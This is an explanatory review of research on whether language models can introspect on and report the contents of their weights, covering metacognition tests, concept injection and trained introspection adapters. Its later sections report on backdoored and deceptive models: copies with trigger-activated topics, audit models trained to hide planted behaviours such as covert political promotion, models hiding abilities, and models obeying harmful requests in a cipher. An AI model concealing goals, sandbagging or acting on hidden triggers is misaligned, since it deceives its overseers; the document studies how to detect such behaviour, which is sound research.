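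The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27 percent of them. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and components in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components gave the right decision 12 percentage points more often than Δ.

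Nobody could have answered these questions, because they either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The woman's address does exist, but the weights may not hold it. It is unclear whether the late components respond as strongly when an answer exists but is missing from the weights.

### Judging by choices

Language models are trained on many texts in which people admit to not knowing something, so a model that admits this may be imitating them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by borrowing from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a difficult trial.

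In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. Its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, so it should pass on questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, and measured how strongly its decisions to answer correlated with its earlier success, controlling for visible clues such as topic, length and rated difficulty. This partial correlation would be 1 if the decisions followed earlier success perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated to it.

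Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how widely they had spread their probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test. This spread predicted their decisions better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models therefore seem to use an internal signal of confidence, but that signal does not reliably indicate whether they are right.

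Visible clues often influenced the decisions as much as this signal did, and some of them misled the models. Several models handed over questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better player would have been alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models were nearly always too inclined to answer questions themselves, which Ackerman thinks may come from post-training.

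The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer to a particular question. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, not always truthfully, that its answer was wrong. It is not shown that answer and has to give a different one. Some answers change whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman compared the results with a version that said the earlier reply had been "lost in transmission". Beyond that baseline, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models apparently did anticipate some of their own answers, since neither guessing, added randomness nor a preference for implausible options could explain their changes on either of the multiple-choice sets.

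All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones have not clearly overcome the problem. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 33 models that can process images to predict their accuracy on various kinds of visual task. When the kinds were compared in pairs, the predictions of 26 open models correctly indicated which was harder in only 52 percent of pairs, while the average accuracy of the other models did so in 94 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86 percent and reached 87, but it scored 94 percent at finding details in high-resolution images, the task it had predicted it would do worst.

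A safety official who wants to find out how much a model knows about a hazardous subject might learn more by asking it a few questions on the subject and looking at the probabilities it assigns to its answers than by asking it how much it knows. In Kim and Moon's test, these probabilities revealed a model's particular weaknesses better than its predictions did, with only five questions of each kind. The test covered visual skills, which are different from stored texts, but the official is also asking about a whole kind of question.

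### When confidence comes from memory

A model that has memorized the solution to one problem may rate itself able to solve others like it. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models rated as solvable, then had the models confirm the rating in a separate step. The researchers then made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent.

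The altered problems should have been about as hard as the originals. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46 percent of them as beyond its abilities, Mistral Large rejected 58 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79 percent. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence in the original problems came from having memorized problems and solutions.

That may be right, but they inferred the memorization from the reversals rather than measuring it directly. They checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand, and a clumsy change of terms could have made some of the others unsolvable. Models may also be more cautious about problems given in a prompt than about problems they have just written.

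If the explanation is correct, a model that is confident only about the original wording overestimates its skill, but its confidence is fair evidence that its weights contain something close to that wording. The songwriter could therefore ask a model to rate how familiar his real verse and slightly altered versions of it are, then compare the ratings, much as the woman could with invented addresses.

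### Measuring whether a yes differs from a no

If a model answers 90 percent of trivia questions correctly and always says yes when asked whether it knows an answer, its self-reports are right 90 percent of the time, but they don't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) therefore use a measure from psychology called type-2 sensitivity ("type 2" means judgments about one's own answers). They ask the factual question in one conversation and ask whether the model knows the answer in another, so the model can't base its self-report on an answer it has just given.

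The measure compares two rates. The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model replied yes, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it also replied yes. The sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If yes is equally common for right and wrong answers, d′ is zero. Park and colleagues treat a value of 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

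Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results on 90.7 percent of questions, the highest of three commercial models. But the published rates imply that it replied yes for 97 percent of the questions it got right and 88 percent of those it got wrong, so its d′ was only 0.68, the lowest of the three. GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.95.

The models' denials were wrong more often than not. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know an answer, it got the question right 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for Gemini and 54 percent for GPT-5.2. This is partly because these models can answer most trivia, so a denial would be true for only a few of the questions.

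With private addresses the balance is reversed. Suppose again that the weights contain the addresses of 2 percent of the people who ask, and that a model says yes as often as Claude did on trivia, which works out to 84 percent of the time when it knew the answer and 53 percent when it didn't. A yes would raise the chance that a particular woman's address is in the weights from 2 percent to about 3, and a no would lower it to about 0.7. The true rates for addresses may be quite different, but a d′ of about 1 is too low to establish whether the weights contain any one person's address.

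Training can raise the sensitivity of small models. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy on factual questions and on whether it said it knew the answers, and moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer it said it knew, one for a correct answer it said it didn't know, one for a wrong answer it said it didn't know, and none for a wrong answer it said it knew. If they had rewarded only agreement between the two replies, a copy could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying it didn't know. The training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02 and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.04 to 0.92.

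They also tested whether this ability extends to newly learned facts. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B answers to questions about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This sounds like what the woman needs, a report about facts learned in one particular stretch of training.

After the training, the model answered 51.1 percent of the fictional questions correctly, and its reports of whether it knew the answer matched its results on 49.0 percent. Replying no every time would have matched on 48.9 percent. The model therefore probably replied no for almost every question, including the half it could answer, and the higher d′ would then depend on a handful of replies.

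### Complete lists and confirmed absence

All of these experiments test whether a model can handle a given question or task. The woman may instead want everything the model holds about her, and to provide that, the model must recognise when it has nothing left to recall. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented diaries. Each diarist wrote between one and eight entries, and every entry was a separate training document with a few random details, such as the time of day.

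The researchers trained small open models on all the entries. For 90 percent of the diarists, the training data also included a request to recall all of that diarist's entries in order, and the full answer. The researchers then made the same request for the remaining diarists. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no extra entries or mistakes.

OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights, passed for 91.9 percent of diarists after training on a set of 32,000. To do so, it must have learned where the list of entries ended for nearly every diarist. Pythia-70M passed for 21.6 percent and Flan-T5 Small for 13.1 percent. Larger models generally did better. Models that failed tended to recall a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes omitting some or inventing extra ones.

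When Prato and colleagues put all of a person's entries into one document, every Flan-T5 model became nearly perfect. The hard part was therefore combining entries from separate documents, and information about a real person is usually spread across documents. The diaries were also easier than real data because their entries were numbered. If the researchers began an answer with the second entry, the models continued with the third. A model could learn a numbered sequence and its last entry for each name, but web pages that mention a private person have no such order. The models had also been trained on this exact task with thousands of other diarists.

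Every diarist had written at least one entry, so the experiment does not show how the models would have responded to a name with no diary. Kadavath and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, despite having seen five worked examples. But choosing that option is a claim about the few answers listed in the prompt, not about everything in the weights, as "I hold nothing about you" would be.

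These tests also treat correctness as a stand-in for knowledge, so they would count the woman's old address as unknown and a lucky guess as known. Kadavath and colleagues mention asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

The researchers could extend the diary experiment to cover absence by adding people who appear elsewhere in the training data but never wrote an entry. They would know what the training data contained about each person, so they could mark "there are no entries" as true or false without relying on correct answers to other questions. They would also have to include some of these people in the practice requests, since a model that had only practised recalling between one and eight entries might well invent one.

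## Whether models have privileged access to their own states

An outsider can often judge how hard a question is or how famous a name is without asking the model. A model's answer about its weights would be more useful if it drew on information that outsiders can't get, or can get only with more effort. Philosophers call such access privileged. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them.

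### A thermometer and a sentence about elephants

Some definitions of introspection don't require privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In one of their two examples, they asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it. Gemini replied that it had jotted down phrases and read the poem aloud several times. It can't read aloud, so they conclude that it was imitating the way people describe writing.

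The other example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from the model's output. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. They count it even though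 the model was reading its own text, since some philosophers think that people also learn about their own minds by interpreting their own behaviour.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, the fever has caused his report, but few people would call it introspection. The paper's stricter definition allows an introspective process to make mistakes. But the process must give information about the model's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

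They repeated the elephant test with four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always said their temperature was "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

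The stricter definition suits anyone deciding whether to ask a model about its contents, since asking has little point if another method would tell them more for the same effort. But the temperature test is weak evidence about models' access to their own states, because a model with excellent access to its own activations could still fail it. The program applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting affects the activations only through the tokens it helped to pick.

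### Predicting one's own answers

It is fairer to ask a model about its own future behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what the second character of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without first writing out the continuation or any reasoning.

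Researchers trained Llama 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On kinds of task that neither model had been trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent, even with more examples. GPT-3.5, however, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

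Binder and colleagues also changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

They suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models couldn't predict anything that depended on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also didn't consistently improve the models' performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

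Self-simulation would be of limited use to the woman who wants to know whether a model contains her address. She could ask what the second digit of the house number would be if someone requested the address, but she could just as easily request the address. Llama predicted its own behavior better than a different model did, but it has no advantage over an outsider who can run Llama on the same question.

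Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that even a model's advantage over other models in describing its own behaviour is evidence of introspection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its statements could fit its own behaviour best even if it had no special access to its own states.

To allow for this, they took 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights and pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differed in one grammatical feature. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

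Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated its stated preference, Δmeta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has privileged access, its Δmeta should follow its own Δdirect more closely than it follows the Δdirect of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

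They found no such advantage once they controlled for how similar the models were. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its preferences measured directly never exceeded 0.25, although the models answered most of the grammar questions correctly. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result for news articles, Wikipedia, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

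Differences in training can help reconcile the two sets of results. Song, Mahowald and Hu gave their models no practice at describing themselves. Binder and colleagues did train their models to do this, but before the training those models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Training seems to create most of the ability, and people who question a commercial chatbot don't usually know whether it has had any such training.

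### Adding a concept to the activations

Both of these experiments compare the model's statements with its behaviour, without changing its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, describes a more direct test. Lindsey changed the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they detected the change.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread". He subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers v that stood for bread. Next he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he changed the activations h at one layer to

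h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before it had written anything that could give the concept away, and then name the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the injection strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. It noticed random numbers injected in place of a concept only when they were much stronger, and even then only 9 times in 100. The injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that they did not simply bias it toward saying yes.

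The result depended on the setting, however. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection. None of the base models he tried gave correct reports more often than false alarms, so post-training seems to matter here too.

In another experiment, he inserted the single word "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it had been an accident. If he added the activations for bread at a point before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Claude was apparently comparing the word with what its earlier activations had been leading up to.

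Lindsey's definition of introspection sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the network rather than through the model's own text, a condition that excludes the elephant test. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. Without this last condition, a model would count as introspecting if a researcher boosted the word "love", asked what it was thinking about, and got "love" merely because the word had become more probable. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that Claude meets this condition. Claude's answers to his yes-or-no question are indirect evidence, because boosting "bread" does not by itself make "yes" more likely.

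### Noticing that something is unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's activations were unusual on exactly the trials in which he had tampered with them, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would have scored as well as one that could detect the tampering itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguished these two abilities by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

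Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues added the option of attributing the change to the prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly replied that nothing had happened. Claude might do better, but nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations to test this.

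In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At its most sensitive layer, the larger Qwen model reported an injection in 54 percent of the trials that produced a usable answer, and it raised no false alarms in 30 control trials. It identified the concept much less often, in at most 14 percent of trials at any layer, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

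At one of the settings where detection worked best, the same injections also led Qwen to reply 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe that it detects something real. They think it detects that its processing is unusual, then guesses the cause. This ability would not help the songwriter, who wants to know whether a particular lyric is in the weights.

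There is also evidence that a model can tell where a change was injected, which takes more than a vague sense that something is wrong. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers kept the visible text the same, injected a change at one of several positions, and asked the model where it was. They found internal components that influenced whether the model reported a change and which position it named.

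Singh and colleagues would still want to know whether the model represents its own states or merely reacts to them. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, and be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. The distinction matters a lot to a philosopher of mind, but the woman doesn't need it, because a crude detector that responded reliably to stored addresses would answer her question.

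Their other objection concerns an experiment that comes closer to the contents of the weights. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a learned fact, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the learned answer and the new one each registered inside the network, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the models to report the level. Llama 3 70B reported the right level for the learned answer 46 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier using only the initial numerical codes for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the model's later activations. It was right 50 percent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the model was right 48 percent of the time and the classifier 57 percent.

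They suspect that the classifier picked up on how common the names are, because models recall facts about frequently mentioned things more reliably. A model asked about the songwriter's biggest hit and his most obscure album track could likewise give sensible answers by judging how famous each song is, and so could anyone who follows music.

Aoki and colleagues also looked for privileged access by testing whether models could control their activations. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. The score came from a probe that measured a feature such as positive sentiment in the activations, but nothing in the conversation revealed this. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the probe's reading or the model's own rating of the sentence moved significantly in the rewarded direction. The effects were small and varied between models. A model might be able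 to read its activations but not steer them, so this is only weak evidence against accurate self-reports.

### Reports that bypass the state

Many studies of introspection train a model to behave in a new way and then ask it to describe the change. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that training can produce the behaviour and the description separately. The description is then correct but doesn't depend on the state it describes.

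Suppose a developer trains a model on a web page that gives the woman's address and complains that AI companies have copied the page. The model might learn from the complaint to say that it contains her address, and it would keep saying so even if someone later removed the address from its weights. Morris and Plunkett think concept injection is the only experiment so far that effectively rules out this kind of learned answer, because the researcher changes the activations directly instead of training the model.

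One way to deal with the objection is to look inside the network for a shared cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences about five features of a product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and much less about its price. The value of a product x to him was

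U(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the product's rating on feature i and pᵢ is how much he cares about it. During training, the model saw only which of two products each character chose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the five values of p.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated strongly with the hidden preferences (0.82), but its stated preferences correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to state its preferences.

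Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports tend to come from the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is unfounded.

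This experiment gives more direct evidence about weights than concept injection does, because training had stored the preferences there. It also shows that a model can badly misreport preferences it has stored. Smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned to make the right choices but tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

### From activations to weights

There are problems with each step of the argument that models can introspect, that the contents of the weights are facts about a model's inner workings, and that a model can therefore report what its weights contain.

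Models can introspect only in a narrow sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Success on one task doesn't imply success on another. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude was best at detecting injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the network, but recognising its own words depended on an earlier layer. He thinks several narrow mechanisms are the simplest explanation.

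The next step conflates a model's states while it handles an input with the contents of its weights. The experiments concern activations during one input, or how the model is disposed to answer that input. A stored address is in the weights whether or not anything retrieves it. The weights that hold it take part in every calculation, but they supply the address only when the activations trigger it.

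Imagine two models with weights θ and θ′. Only θ contains the woman's address, and the two compute exactly the same activations for any prompt that has nothing to do with her. Someone now asks each of them, "Do you contain any private addresses?" If x is this prompt, then

f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x),

so both models give every possible reply with the same probability. If neither contains any other address, the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. Perfect access to their activations would not help, because the activations contain no trace of the difference.

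Training a real model on a page that contains a woman's address would change many weights slightly, and this could alter the activations a little even for unrelated prompts. But the model would have to recognise that small change as her address without another version of itself to compare it with. People have a similar difficulty with their memories. Nobody can list every telephone number they know by introspection, and most people would need a name to start from.

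A model may not report a state even when that state is present in its activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an internal "pain" state that changed their behaviour and that the researchers could still read from the activations at the point where the answer forms. Yet the models reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where they reported it 2.2 percentage points more often. The information was available to the models, since they could learn to name the state without error.

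Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models denied that a thought had been injected. They measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. The safety official therefore can't rely on a model's denial alone, because its earlier layers may have detected a signal that the answer doesn't reveal.

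### When the question names the item

A good reply to the argument about θ and θ′ is that a question can bring the item it asks about into the activations, which gives the model something to introspect on. The woman will probably type her name, and perhaps the address too, rather than ask about private addresses in general, and those words may activate whatever the weights contain about her. Ferrando and colleagues saw this happen with the names of basketball players. The characters in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment are another example, since every request for a report named the character and the kind of product.

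This helps most with the question "Do you contain X?" It suggests how a model could tell an address it had learned from one it had just read. A model predicts each token of the address before reading it, so if the address is in the weights, the model should have given the correct house number a fairly high probability. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that Claude can compare a word with its earlier expectations. A "yes" could then mean that the model had expected the address, rather than that it was repeating the woman's message.

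It is doubtful that models answer this way. They would have to turn the probability of a piece of text into a statement about it. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested something close to this and found correlations of no more than 0.25. Their subject was grammar, and models may do better with addresses, but there is no strong reason to expect it. A model may also be responding to the familiar name. Lindsey notes that Claude seems to recognise a name through a separate mechanism from the ones that retrieve facts about it. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people, too, can judge whether they have memorised something by how familiar it seems, without consulting the memory itself.

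By Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, whether a model has privileged access also depends on who is asking. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can calculate how strongly the model expected the address. This takes about as much computation as asking the model and gives a number instead of a yes or no, so the model's access is not privileged compared with the researcher's. The woman has only a chat window, so the model's answer might give her information she can't get any other way, provided the model says yes to her real address more readily than to invented ones.

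Naming the person helps less with "What do you contain about X?" Her name may lead the model to recall her employer and street, but recall requires no introspection. The model will still miss anything that its weights link to her only in the other direction, from the fact to her name. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name of Tom Cruise's mother, for example, it failed to name him as her son.

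Naming the person hardly helps a model answer "Do you contain nothing about X?" Even if the name activates nothing, another form of it might, as with Max Schrems. To answer correctly, the model would need to know that no other wording would bring anything up, and its activations during this one prompt provide very little evidence about that.

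## Training models and tools to report what training put in

Models are poor at reporting their own contents unaided, but training might improve their reports, and a separate tool might read the contents from a model's weights or activations. To check either approach, researchers need to know what the model has learned. In most of this work, they therefore first teach it something by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

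### Traits that no training text describes

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a consistent tendency, such as risk-seeking or risk-aversion. The examples never described the tendency, but the models could often say what it was. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out that training on risky choices may also have taught the models to call themselves risk-seeking. If so, the models' reports would not depend on the tendency itself.

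A model can also easily guess right when the only options are risk-seeking and risk-averse. Plunkett and colleagues therefore taught GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, preferences that are much harder to guess. They used the design that Atkinson and colleagues later borrowed for Gregor Samsa and his washing machines. For example, Macbeth was choosing between condos, and random numbers set how much he cared about features such as floor area and ceiling height.

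The researchers had the models make new choices and estimated from these how much weight they gave each feature. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the models reported how much each feature mattered, and these reports correlated with their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those choices at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos explains little of the accuracy.

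After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models' reports for the other half improved, reaching correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not taught them. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Reports this approximate are still useful for describing preferences, such as someone's taste in condos, but not for facts that must be exact, such as a house number.

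Whether a model can report something may depend on where training stored it. Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights from two versions of Qwen3 32B, a few layers at a time. The version that described its preferences accurately relied on weights five or six layers earlier than the version that didn't. A 14-billion-weight model also gave markedly better reports when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. If so, a model could use information in one kind of answer but be unable to mention it in another.

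### Teaching a model to describe a change in its weights

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to state what a round of fine-tuning had taught them. They stored each change as a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter replaces it with

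W′ = W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter stores 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The researchers first made changes to a model's weights that they could already describe correctly. They chose 4,760 topics, used a language model to write answers full of references to each one, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each set of answers. They also trained each copy to bring up its topic only when the message contained a trigger. For one copy, the topic was the NBA and the trigger was the opening "Your SEP code is 432". When asked whether language models were smart, this copy compared them to star basketball players if the code was present and otherwise gave an ordinary answer.

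Next they trained one more adapter, D, to make any of these copies name its topic. They attached D to a copy Mᵢ, asked the question q, "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted D to make the correct answer yᵢ more probable. Over n copies, this means minimising

L(D) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with D attached).

The copies themselves stayed fixed. The question and D were the same for every copy, so D could succeed only by making the answer depend on what differed between the copies.

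They held back 100 copies for testing and had another language model rate how close each answer came to the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, answers averaged 4.76 with D and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing worked about as well as D when the trigger was put before each question, but an outsider would not know to do that. D also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

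Training D on thousands of labelled copies gives the model a comparison with other versions of itself, which a model ordinarily lacks. Goel and colleagues leave open whether D responds to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

A second experiment came closer to the question "What do you contain?" The researchers fine-tuned each copy on 100 invented news stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and took care that no story stated the headline in one sentence. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 of these copies, recovered the headlines of copies it had not been trained on with an average score of 4.22. Having a copy write a news story and then summarising it scored lower, because the stories added details that the headline lacked.

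The adapters failed on tasks they had not been trained for. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on the topic copies, so neither was much better than simply asking. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the trigger instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right, and the result was the same for all five models they tried. They tentatively suggest that triggers are harder to recover because the model only has to recognise them. Similarly, if a program stores a password only in scrambled form and prints "yes" when someone enters it, reading the program reveals that it can print "yes", but not what the password is. A tool with this weakness might show that a model gives out home addresses, but not whose names trigger it to do so.

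### Hidden habits and side effects

Training adapters on a wider range of examples helps them handle unfamiliar cases. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and about 600 copies of it with six kinds of planted behaviour. For example, one copy mentioned tidal pools in every conversation, and another played down the risk of fire. They first trained their adapter on correct descriptions, then trained it to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

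The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours such as covertly promoting Russia's interests. The models had also been trained not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With the adapter, at least one guess was right for 59 percent of the models, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best existing tool that examines a model's internals.

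The adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, mostly ones from the adapter's own training. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of it to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide some of their abilities. The adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33 percent of responses for those models and 15.8 percent of responses for models with other faults. If 2 percent of all models hid abilities, one such report would raise the probability that a given model was hiding them to only about 4 percent.

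The adapter's true reports can also be incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter revealed at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, and the models learned only to produce the replies.

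Planted behaviours may also be easier to report than changes nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They measured whether each had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report the shift. For unfamiliar models and unfamiliar kinds of request, a standard adapter chose correctly between "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged" 47 percent of the time for Qwen models and 44 percent for Gemma models. Always giving the most common answer in training would have scored 48 and 51 percent respectively.

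Yoshida and colleagues' own adapter receives the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. It reached 56 percent for Qwen and 52 percent for Gemma, a real advantage for only one of the two. When the kinds of request were new but the models were not, a simple probe trained on the activations did better on average than either adapter. Unlike a probe, an adapter can describe the change in words, but its descriptions were not based on better information.

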